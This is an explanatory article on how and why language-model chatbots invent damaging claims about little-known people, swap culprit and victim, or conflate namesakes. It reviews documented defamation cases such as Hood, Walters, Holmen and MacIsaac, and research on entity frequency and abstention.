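# Why language models swap culprit and victim and invent damaging claims about little-known people

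## How does a chatbot come to say anything about a person?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. When users ask about other people, some of the answers are false, and some are also damaging. Chatbots have falsely described whistleblowers, court reporters and private citizens as criminals.

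The two errors that matter most here are inventing a story about someone who hardly appears in the text a model learned from, and giving a real person the wrong part in a real event. They may have different causes, and a check that catches one may miss the other, but both come from the same process of generating text.

### Predicting the next word

Tilda Marrowby, a woman invented for this example, kept the books at the harbour office of a small port. She noticed that money was missing and told the police. The only mentions of her on the public internet are two articles in a local newspaper. A user asks a chatbot, "Who is Tilda Marrowby?"

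The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer so far reads "Tilda Marrowby is a" and the model gives "British" a probability of 0.3. If "novelist" then gets 0.2, the chance of "British novelist" is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. No step in this calculation compares the words with the facts about Marrowby, who never wrote a novel. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) warns that the most likely next words may not be the most accurate.

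The software usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the paper, and getting three different dates, all wrong. Sampling explains why the dates differed but not why they were wrong, since a program that always took the most likely token could have repeated one wrong date every time.

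The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model on a stretch of text, compare its prediction with the actual next word, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that word slightly more likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's predictions are close to random early in training, but it later favours "right", "around" or "back". This first and largest stage is called pretraining. Further stages train the model to answer questions and to decline some of them.

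Sentences in pretraining text are not labelled as true or false. A model can learn spelling and closing brackets from many examples because they follow rules. No rule determines a person's birthday or the part Marrowby played at the harbour office. Unless the model has learned such a fact from text that mentions it, it can only infer something plausible from patterns elsewhere in the data.

### Memory and retrieval

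A model's parametric memory is what it can state from its trained weights alone, without looking anything up. The weights hold no record for Marrowby that a clerk could read and correct, as a database would. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes converting the company's training text into tokens without indexing it or linking it to individuals.

Parametric memory is nonetheless very large. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, tried to write out as much of GPT-5.1's memory as they could. They prompted the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the people, places and things in its answers, and so on for 70 days. The result was 38.4 million short statements about 1.6 million distinct people, places, organisations and things. Human checkers compared 200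 statements with the web and judged 94.5 percent true and 2 percent false. In a sample of 1,000 subjects, more than a third had no entry in Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, so the memory extends well beyond famous subjects.

These accuracy figures do not carry over to Marrowby, though, because the method gathers facts about subjects that the model itself has brought up. A user may instead choose a name about which the weights hold almost no information.

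The second route is retrieval, in which the product fetches documents, for example by web search, and places them in the model's input before it answers. The model still predicts one token after another, but its input now includes the two newspaper articles, which make "bookkeeper" a much more likely continuation than "novelist". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and it typically rewrites the question into one or more search queries first. It may therefore answer "Who is Tilda Marrowby?" from memory one time and from retrieved pages another.

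Retrieval can introduce its own errors. A page may be wrong or out of date, the search may return pages about somebody else, or the model may misreport a correct page. EBU (2025), the union of European public broadcasters, had journalists rate more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which had access to current news. The journalists found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of the answers, and missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31 percent. Those assistants are now more than a year old, and the figures cover news in general, with no separate count for claims about people.

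### Three ways to be wrong about Tilda Marrowby

Fabrication is a false statement about a person that has no basis in any text about them. For example, a chatbot might falsely say that Marrowby went to prison for tax fraud when no text connects her with that crime.

Suppose instead that the chatbot falsely answers that Marrowby stole the money from the harbour office. The office and the theft are real, but Marrowby reported the theft. This is role inversion, a false statement that links a person to a real event but gives them the wrong part in it. Almost every word of such an answer could come from a truthful newspaper article.

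Finally, suppose that a second Tilda Marrowby, a botanist on another continent, has published a guide to mosses, and the chatbot says the bookkeeper wrote it. This error is called name conflation, in which a chatbot attributes facts about one person to another with the same or a similar name.

Language models easily conflate people who share a name because they learn from strings of letters. In ordinary text, only the surrounding words can distinguish one "Tilda Marrowby" from another. Hu and colleagues found that treating each distinct name in their collection as one entity would have merged 131,990 entities into 41,275. A smaller trial run on ancient Babylon merged several different men called Zechariah.

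*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested whether five models could tell if two mentions in historical sources referred to the same person, using figures from the Mongol world. Five of the test items paired different people with identical names. Given the name alone, every model got all five wrong, which is unsurprising because an identical name can't distinguish two people. With evidence beyond the name, one of the models told four of the pairs apart and abstained on the fifth. Five items are very few, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the number. The question "Who is Tilda Marrowby?" also gives a chatbot only a name.

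Retrieval does not remove the difficulty, because a search engine also starts from the name. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that gathers an expert's public writings from the web, includes a check to avoid silently merging, for example, an economist with a basketball coach. It first runs a web search and uses a language model to judge whether several notable people share the name. If so, it asks the user to pick one, or stops if no user is available. The check would help less with two obscure people who share a name, because it looks for notable ones.

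The three errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a third Tilda Marrowby really did go to prison for tax fraud, the first answer was a conflation, not a fabrication. Ruling that out would mean searching everything the model learned from, which outsiders can rarely do. Much of the literature doesn't separate the three errors. OpenAI, for instance, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which covers all of them.

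### How often a name appears

Entity frequency is how often a person or thing appears in a model's training data. A lightly documented person is someone whose name appears in few of the training texts, such as Marrowby, with her two newspaper articles. Developers' privacy measures may make her name rarer still. Before training, OpenAI removes duplicate content and masks many personal details to reduce the chance that a model learns about private individuals.

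For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count how often a name appears in the training data, because the data are secret. Researchers use substitute measures instead, mainly the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They assume that subjects with many readers also attract many writers, and so appear often in text from the web. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, relies on this assumption and combines page views with several other counts, such as the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of links to it. Page views are related to how often a name occurs in a body of writing, but *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that they reflect public attention instead.

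In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested how well Wikipedia page views stand in for how often a name occurs in a model's training data. They could count the occurrences directly because they used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the complete training data. They indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens, which took 16 large computers a week. From Wikidata they drew 5,000 random people, counted how often each person's name and aliases occurred in the data, and kept the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent. They did the same for places, organisations, works of art and products. Then they compared the counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

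They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put everyone in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 for all 400 people, 0.56 for the 200 most frequent, and 0.003 for the 200 least frequent.

The high overall figure is partly due to the design, which left out the middle of the list, so any measure that separates the famous from the obscure will score well. The near-zero figure may not be the fault of page views alone, because differences in frequency among very rare names may be small, and a count of a name also includes namesakes. Mozafari and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, but a string count still combines mentions of different people named Tilda Marrowby. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models and training data for studying how models acquire knowledge, avoids this by tagging each mention with the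 entity it refers to. Its developers found that searching by these tags retrieved relevant passages better than searching by name.

Asking the model does not solve the problem. When asked which person in each pair was more popular, the larger of the two OLMo models produced a ranking that matched the true counts closely across all 400 people (0.84) but barely at all among the rarest 200 (0.14).

Page views can separate well-known people from little-known ones, but they cannot rank the little-known ones. They also exist only for people with a Wikipedia page, which most private citizens don't have. When a study reports that errors rise as page views fall, the people it calls "rare" are usually still better documented than Marrowby.

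### Answering, erring and abstaining

When asked about a person whose name was rare in its training data, a model can abstain, meaning that it outputs "I don't know" or declines to answer instead of guessing. A question can therefore lead to a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention, but a single accuracy score doesn't separate the last two. The table gives hypothetical results for three models on the same 100 questions about people.

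| Invented model | Accuracy (right) | Error rate (wrong) | Abstention rate | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% | 5% | 92% |
| B | 35% | 15% | 50% | 23% |
| C | 88% | 10% | 2% | 83% |

Model A is more accurate than model B but gives a false answer nearly four times as often. Model C has the lowest error rate, but only because it lacks so few of the answers. When it does lack one, it nearly always guesses. The last column matters most for a person about whom little has been written, because the model will usually lack the answer.

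Real models differ in the same way. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22 percent, but only 26 percent incorrectly, because it abstained on the other 52 percent.

More recent tests score guessing directly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and business, deducts points for wrong answers but not for abstaining. Its current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), reports a "hallucination rate" that corresponds to the table's last column, with partly correct answers counted among those that were not right. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest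 hallucination rate, 4 percent.

OpenAI trains its models to avoid giving out private or sensitive information about individuals. A chatbot that declines to discuss Tilda Marrowby may be doing so to protect her privacy or because it has no information about her. These benchmarks were not designed to distinguish between the two reasons, and both kinds of refusal count equally toward the abstention rate.

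## What have chatbots falsely said about real people, and how well documented were they?

Tilda Marrowby is fictional, but fabrication, role inversion and name conflation have all happened to real people. Court filings, complaints and press reports from 2023 to 2026 describe nine people whom chatbots or AI search summaries falsely linked to crimes or misconduct. Most of the evidence comes from those people or their lawyers, and some of it is allegations that no court has yet tested. The training data is secret, so books, broadcasts and press coverage have to serve as rough signs of how well documented each person was.

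### The right event, the wrong part

Brian Hood worked at Note Printing Australia, a banknote printer owned by the Reserve Bank of Australia, and reported that the company was bribing foreign officials. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reports that members of the public told Hood that ChatGPT was falsely naming him among the guilty. *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (Washington Post, 2023) adds that the false account included a guilty plea and a prison sentence. Hood told the newspaper that the machine had created the story "from scratch". ChatGPT did invent his guilt, but the employer, the scandal and the bribes were real.

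The answers almost certainly came from parametric memory. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in the Walters case, describes a ChatGPT model in use in May 2023 as having no internet connection, and Hood's lawyers had already written to the company that March. Hood was moderately well documented, in a court judgment that praised his conduct and in press coverage of a large bribery affair. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) reports that he decided not to sue, partly because of the cost and partly because a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower. The newer model may have been better, but by then news stories about the mistake had also put many more descriptions of his true role online.

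Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on criminal trials for years. When he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present his articles, the answers falsely described him as the perpetrator of crimes whose trials he had covered. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) attributes this to the training data, in which his name would have appeared near words for abuse, violence and fraud. Nobody outside Microsoft can test that inference. Copilot can also search the web, so the same articles may have reached the model as retrieved pages.

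There may have been thousands of sentences near Bernklau's name but very few about him, because national and international newspapers published his work and a byline contains no information about the reporter's own life. A simple count of his name would probably still rank him as well documented. Microsoft responded by setting a fixed reply to questions about the case, explaining the error and stating that he is not guilty.

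James Keene's complaint concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug offence in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence, then agreed to work as a prison informant against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction has since been expunged, and his memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May and June 2025, Overviews responded to innocuous searches such as "Jimmy Keene net worth" by falsely stating that he was serving life without parole, in one instance for three murders. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes a court's account of these allegations.

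Each Overview linked to a Wikipedia page as its source, but the page did not contain the false statements. Retrieval had apparently found a suitable document, and the error arose between the document and the summary. The false life sentence looks like the culprit's part in Keene's story, which is why the case counts as a role inversion, but no one has traced its origin. On 14 September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let most of the libel claim proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports an amended complaint alleging that the false life sentence reappeared in June 2026.

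Accurate texts linked all three men to the crimes. But such a link doesn't require fame, and Marrowby's two newspaper articles could be enough to create one.

### Stories without a basis

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who had never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT in August 2024 who he was. It falsely answered that he had killed two of his sons. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the digital rights group that took up his case, notes that the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

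The correct details could be lucky guesses, or they could come from text about Holmen in the training data or from his earlier searches that day. BBC's *ChatGPT falsely told man he killed his children* (2025) reports that, according to noyb, he had made a number of searches, including one for his brother's name, and that these had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". noyb acknowledged that these searches could have influenced the answer about his children. The different false stories suggest that the model was guessing afresh each time, not repeating one false statement it had learned. But the possible influence of the earlier searches makes the case a poor test of what the model would produce from the name alone. noyb says OpenAI does not reply to requests for access to personal data, so it remains unclear where the correct details came from.

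ChatGPT did not yet search the web to answer such questions, so the answer came from what the model had learned in training. Once it began searching, the false story stopped appearing. noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025 and asked it to fine OpenAI.

Models can invent stories even about people who are better documented than Holmen, such as Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University who has written for *USA Today*. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor then studying whether AI companies could be liable for libel, asked ChatGPT for a list of law professors who had sexually harassed someone. The list falsely included Turley. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?*, the entry placed him at the wrong university, put him on a class trip that never took place, and cited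 a *Washington Post* article that does not exist.

Volokh's prompt supplied the accusation and left the model to find names, whereas Holmen supplied a name and the model produced the story. Any innocent professor on Volokh's list would therefore have been falsely accused. Given the date, the model's answer probably came from memory here too. Turley responded in a newspaper column. ABA Journal also mentions the cartoonist Ted Rall. ChatGPT falsely said that another cartoonist, who is a friend of Rall's, had accused him of plagiarism.

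The best-recorded conversation is the one about Mark Walters, an American radio host. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news website and then sat on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. OpenAI's filing follows the log:

1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary.
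2. He opened a new conversation and gave only the web address of the complaint. The reply stated, correctly, that the model could not read documents on the internet.
3. He entered the address again. This time he received a false summary, in which the lawsuit concerned embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation.
4. He asked once more, and the answer falsely named Walters as the defendant.

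Riehl then asked for the text of the complaint. Browning recounts that ChatGPT produced a complete but fabricated document with an erroneous case number. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the real complaint did not mention him. This was a fabrication rather than a role inversion, because the embezzlement was invented and Walters had no role in the real lawsuit for ChatGPT to misstate.

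ChatGPT gave a correct summary when its input contained the document and an invented one when it did not. It also invented the crime before Walters's name appeared in the conversation, when the story did not yet have a named culprit.

The reason the model filled it with Walters is less clear. He hosts two nationally syndicated shows and told the court that his programme reaches 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment, so he was not obscure. OpenAI's filing describes him as a semi-official spokesperson for the foundation, and Nieman Lab suggests that the training data had associated the two. This is plausible, but there is only one answer to judge it by. Riehl and Walters re-entered the exact prompts the next day and could not reproduce the error, as one might expect from software that samples its tokens at random. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

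### Another person's record

Jeffery Battle is a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and promotes himself online as "the Aerospace Professor". In 2023 he found that Microsoft's Bing was displaying a short biography of him. It correctly listed his company, degrees and university post, then, after the word "However", falsely attributed to him the prison sentence of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", since each statement was true of one of the two men.

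The summary linked to a Wikipedia page about the convicted man, which suggests that the error came from retrieval. It conflated the two men despite the middle name and the different spelling of the first name. The professor had a website and an autobiography, but these are mostly his own accounts of himself, and he was probably less well documented than the convicted man. According to his complaint, the false text disappeared several times after he reported it and then resurfaced elsewhere in the search results. A federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024.

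Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, has been well known since the 1990s and has won a Juno, the country's main music award. In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled one of his concerts after reading a Google summary that falsely described him as a sex offender. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) attributes the error to the summary mixing his biography with that of another man with the same last name. MacIsaac gave the same explanation in the Lethbridge Herald (2025), saying the content came from online articles about that man.

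Google did not confirm this in detail. Its spokesperson told The Globe and Mail only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context". But after Google had changed the results for searches of MacIsaac's name alone, a search that combined his name with a town connected to the other man still produced the false claim of a conviction. This fits the explanation that the model confused the two men, and would be hard to explain if it had invented the story outright. Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that MacIsaac sued in February 2026 and ended the suit on 29 July.

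Companies can also be falsely accused, even when they don't share a name with anyone. A Google summary falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer. According to the company's complaint, which Browning summarises, two of the four pages Google cited were about the attorney general suing other solar businesses. The complaint also lists customers who cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, after reading about the nonexistent lawsuit. Nobody in the MacIsaac or Battle cases has documented losses so precisely.

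### Robby Starbuck

Such errors also affect better-known people. Robby Starbuck is an American conservative activist known for social media campaigns against the diversity policies of large companies. In August 2024, another user of the social network X posted a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot falsely linked Starbuck to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, when he was at home in Tennessee.

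Browning, citing the complaint, reports that within a week the account also included the false claim that Starbuck had filmed inside the building, and by April 2025 the false claim that he had pleaded guilty. Meta's lawyers had said in August 2024 that the company had taken steps to prevent inaccurate answers about him. After he sued, a senior Meta executive apologised and admitted that the company's fix had not addressed "the underlying problem". Starbuck also alleges that ChatGPT and Grok identified the claims as false when he asked about them. If so, one system was wrong about him despite his prominence, while two others got the same facts right.

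It is not known whether Meta's chatbot drew on memory, retrieved pages or both. Starbuck settled with Meta and, according to LegalReader, a legal news site, agreed to advise the company on reducing such errors. He is also suing Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot generated false accusations of sexual assault against him. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed that case to continue, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

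### The cases side by side

The third column in the table gives the most likely source of each false answer. "Memory" stands for parametric memory.

| Person | Kind of error | Source of the answer | Documentation before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Role inversion | Memory, almost certainly | Moderate: press coverage and a court judgment |
| Martin Bernklau | Role inversion | Unclear | Many articles by him, probably few about him |
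| James Keene | Role inversion, probably (allegations) | Retrieval, with a link to Wikipedia | High: memoir and television series |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Fabrication | Memory, perhaps influenced by earlier searches | Very low: private citizen |
| Jonathan Turley | Fabrication | Memory, probably | High: law professor and newspaper columnist |
| Mark Walters | Fabrication | Memory | High: syndicated radio host |
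| Robby Starbuck | Fabrication (partly allegations) | Unclear | High: national activist |
| Jeffery Battle | Name conflation | Retrieval, with a link to the other man's page | Low to moderate: mostly his own website and book |
| Ashley MacIsaac | Name conflation | Retrieval, probably | High: award-winning musician |

Only Holmen clearly has little written about him, with Battle perhaps the next closest. Chatbots fabricated claims about both well-documented and little-documented people. Both conflations came from search products, which suggests that a linked source may be about the wrong person.

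### What the record leaves out

A case enters the record only when someone asks the question, recognises the answer as false and complains, so the table isn't evidence that chatbots mostly go wrong about well-known people. Bernklau and Holmen happened to look themselves up. Hood learned of the false claims about him from members of the public, and Starbuck from a stranger's post. Riehl had been a friend of Walters for more than a decade and knew at once that the answer was wrong. Another user might have believed it, and because the error never recurred, Walters would have had no way to discover it.

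MacIsaac learned of the false summary only because the First Nation told him why it had cancelled. He told The Globe and Mail that he might have lost earlier work without realising it, if other venues had read the same thing and quietly booked someone else. A landlord or employer who turned down a private person after a similar search would usually give no reason. Nieman Lab expects that many more cases remain undiscovered, which seems right, although they can't be counted from press reports.

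Prominent people can also publicize an error more easily. Walters has a radio audience, Turley could write a column, and Starbuck could sue two of the largest companies in the world. Even Hood, an elected mayor whose case made international news, said he did not go to court partly because of the cost. He would also have had to show how many people had read the false answers, which is hard because users' conversations are private.

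The record is just as selective about the kind of error, because a false accusation of murder makes the news and a wrong date of birth usually does not. noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, in April 2024, was about a public figure's incorrect birth date. The many crimes in the table therefore can't show that models invent crimes more often than jobs, prizes or relatives.

The main problem with these cases is that we don't know how many questions were asked in total, so we can't calculate error rates. Suppose a question about a little-known person is 100 times as likely to produce a damaging false answer as one about a well-known person, but users ask about well-known people 1,000 times as often. There would still be ten times as many false answers about well-known people, and almost all press reports would be about them. To find the actual rates, researchers have to ask a model the same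 questions about many people, both well-known and little-known, and count the errors.

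## Are false claims concentrated among people who rarely appear in training data?

A chatbot is much more likely to give a false answer about a person who rarely appears in its training data. Studies since 2022 have found this in models of very different sizes. But users ask more often about well-known people, so well-known people may account for most of the false answers users see. They are also more exposed to errors in which the model draws on something it has learned about the person and still answers wrongly.

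### More documents, better answers

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 percent of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000.

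To test whether questions about rare subjects are simply harder, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that only ever had a few. This suggests that models do badly on rare subjects because they have seen few documents about them, rather than because the questions are harder.

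Counting only how many documents mentioned the subject predicted accuracy less well. When the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, that count no longer predicted accuracy. A count for Martin Bernklau, the court reporter, would be misleading in the same way because his name appears in many bylines.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured a subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. Its test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions built from Wikidata and covers 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion weights answered 15 percent correctly, and a version of the far larger GPT-3 answered 19 percent correctly. Larger models did better overall, but mostly because they improved on popular subjects. For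 some kinds of fact, popularity hardly mattered, because a model could guess the answer from the name. A model can often guess a person's country this way, but usually not their occupation.

Both of these tests used short questions on many subjects. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, ran a test more like looking up a person. They asked three systems to "Tell me a bio of" each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into short statements and checked them against English Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58 percent of ChatGPT's statements. The figure was about 80 percent for the people who appeared most often in training text and about 16 percent for the rarest.

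Some unsupported statements may be true, because little-known people tend to have short Wikipedia pages that omit many true details. The 16 percent therefore probably understates ChatGPT's accuracy somewhat. The figures cover only the biographies ChatGPT wrote, which contained about 35 statements each, and leave out the 14 percent of people for whom it abstained. PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering, scored higher overall (71.5 percent), but its score also fell by about half between the best-known and the rarest people.

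### Two kinds of wrong answer

These scores treat all errors alike. A model may produce a common name or a plausible date because it has learned nothing about a person, or it may have learned a good deal and pick the wrong item from that. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, devised a way to tell these errors apart and counted how often each occurs for well-known and little-known people.

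Two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed 12,293 unfinished sentences about people in Wikidata, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". Each sentence left out the person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, and each model filled in the answer it rated most likely. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and 8,787 wrong ones.

The researchers then measured how much each wrong answer depended on the person's name. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pass information from earlier words to the position where it predicts the next one. The researchers blocked attention from the name and compared the probabilities of the possible next words before and after. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

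Suppose a model completes "The name of the father of Tilda Marrowby is" with "John", which had a probability of 8 percent. If the model's probabilities for the next word barely change when it can no longer use her name, then "John" was a guess it could have made about almost anyone. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination. If the probabilities change a lot, the answer is an associated hallucination, which draws on something the model has learned about the person. Their example is a model that falsely gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that appears near his name in many texts.

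An error counted as associated if it changed the probabilities more than correct answers did on average, and as unassociated otherwise. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Some correct answers must also fall below the average, so an error just below it may still draw on real information about the person. A different cutoff would move errors from one category to the other without changing the total number of errors.

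Finally, the researchers divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The table shows LLaMA's results for the lowest and highest groups. The last two rows can be calculated from the first three.

| LLaMA-3-8B's answers | Least-viewed people | Most-viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucination | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucination | 94% | 34% |
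| All wrong answers | 95% | 48% |
| Associated share of wrong answers | about 1% | about 29% |

The error rate is about twice as high for the least-viewed people, which agrees with the earlier studies. But associated errors are 14 times as common among the most-viewed. A model is much less likely to guess blindly about famous people, but it has more information about them to mix up.

The table also allows a rough comparison of how reliable a model is when it has learned something relevant about a person. Excluding unassociated errors, LLaMA was wrong in 1 of every 6 remaining answers about the least-viewed people and 14 of every 66, or about 1 in 5, about the most-viewed. The first fraction is very uncertain because it was calculated from percentages rounded to whole numbers. But these figures give no sign that a model is better at choosing among the things it has learned about a person when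 that person is famous.

The 95 percent error rate probably does not apply to current chatbots. Both models are small by today's standards, and Cheang and colleagues used the plain pretrained versions, without the later training that teaches a model to decline questions. The prompts were also unfinished sentences, which are more naturally completed with a name or a date than with "I don't know". The contrast between the two groups is more informative than either error rate. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

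An invented life story for a stranger should usually be an unassociated error, because the model has little or nothing to draw on. A role inversion should usually be an associated error, because the model has to connect the person with a real event before it can give them the wrong part in it. This is an inference, since none of the sentences in the study were about events. If it is right, role inversions should be harder to detect, because the methods that Cheang and colleagues tried caught unassociated errors far more reliably.

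### Larger models and a smaller gap

The largest commercial models have since stored many more facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia about people and many other subjects. They asked whether models make errors about rare subjects because they never stored the facts or because they stored them but can't produce them when asked.

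To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the fact appeared. They counted the fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing part or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They also asked about the same fact in four ordinary questions, without the passage, and counted it as recalled only if the model got all four right most of the time.

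Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-viewed fifth. But when it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts about popular subjects and only 63.3 percent of those about rare ones. When it generated intermediate text before answering, these figures rose to about 96 and 83 percent.

Multiplying the two stages together gives the share of all facts that the model could not reliably produce. Without thinking, this was about 40 percent for rare subjects and 16 percent for popular ones. With thinking, it was about 21 and 5 percent. Failures became less common in both groups, and the gap between them narrowed from 24 percentage points to about 16. But the remaining failures were more concentrated among rare subjects, where the failure rate was more than four times the rate for popular ones,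 compared with two and a half times without thinking.

A model could fail this test by getting just one of the four questions wrong, so these figures are not quite error rates in the sense of the earlier studies. The 94.5 percent figure would also be a poor estimate for someone like Tilda Marrowby. Wikipedia is a favoured source of training text, and Calderon and colleagues describe its facts as relatively prominent, whereas two articles in a local newspaper may have left much weaker traces in the weights, or none.

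The best-known subjects in a specialised field may still be obscure on the internet as a whole. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) divided the subjects within each field into well-known, middling and obscure. In most fields accuracy was much lower for the obscure ones, but in academia GPT-4 answered only 16 percent of questions correctly even about the best-known subjects.

### Beyond Wikipedia

A test built on Wikipedia can't include most private citizens. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) instead used 7,917 names of people, companies, places and products taken from real conversations with chatbots. Of these, 52 percent had no Wikipedia page. Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each name, and software compared the statements with pages found by a web search.

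All eight models tested this way produced fewer fully correct paragraphs about subjects without a Wikipedia page than about subjects with one. The researchers conclude that models hallucinate more about subjects without a page. This may well be true, but the score doesn't establish it, because it gives zero to abstentions as well as to paragraphs with any false statement.

People were among the harder subjects for GPT-4o. The web pages supported 88 percent of its statements about people, compared with about 94 percent for places, culture and computing. But Zhao and colleagues do not give a separate figure for people without a Wikipedia page. They also removed ambiguous names, which excludes most mix-ups between people who share a name. And they removed subjects for which the search found no usable page, which excludes the most obscure people.

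Researchers usually can't check what a model says about a private person. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, got around this by testing models on himself. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from several companies and marked every false statement in their answers. He describes himself as not widely known, and he has no known namesakes, so the false statements were unlikely to be facts about someone else with his name.

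Thirteen of the 33 models in his ranking made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The other 20 each made between one and at least ten errors. Grok 4 made nine, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro made four. Most of the errors concerned his career. Models gave the wrong university or year for his doctorate, invented names for his research group, and in three cases falsely credited him with a grant from the European Research Council. None of the errors he lists is an accusation of a crime.

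Some of the 13 error-free models may have avoided errors partly by writing less. Monperrus notes that many answers contained the phrase "I don't have", and the models he names as using it include six of the 13. Grok 4 also used the phrase but still made errors. o4-mini, which abstained on only 1 percent of the questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, made seven errors here, while GPT-5 mini made none. This fits the idea that willingness to abstain matters more than knowledge for a person like Monperrus, but two models are too few to establish it.

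One biography per model is too little to rank the models reliably. The test also can't show whether errors are concentrated among little-known people, because Monperrus did not give the models the same prompt about anyone famous. It does show that a high error rate isn't inevitable for someone who is not famous, though a researcher with many publications is far better documented than most private citizens.

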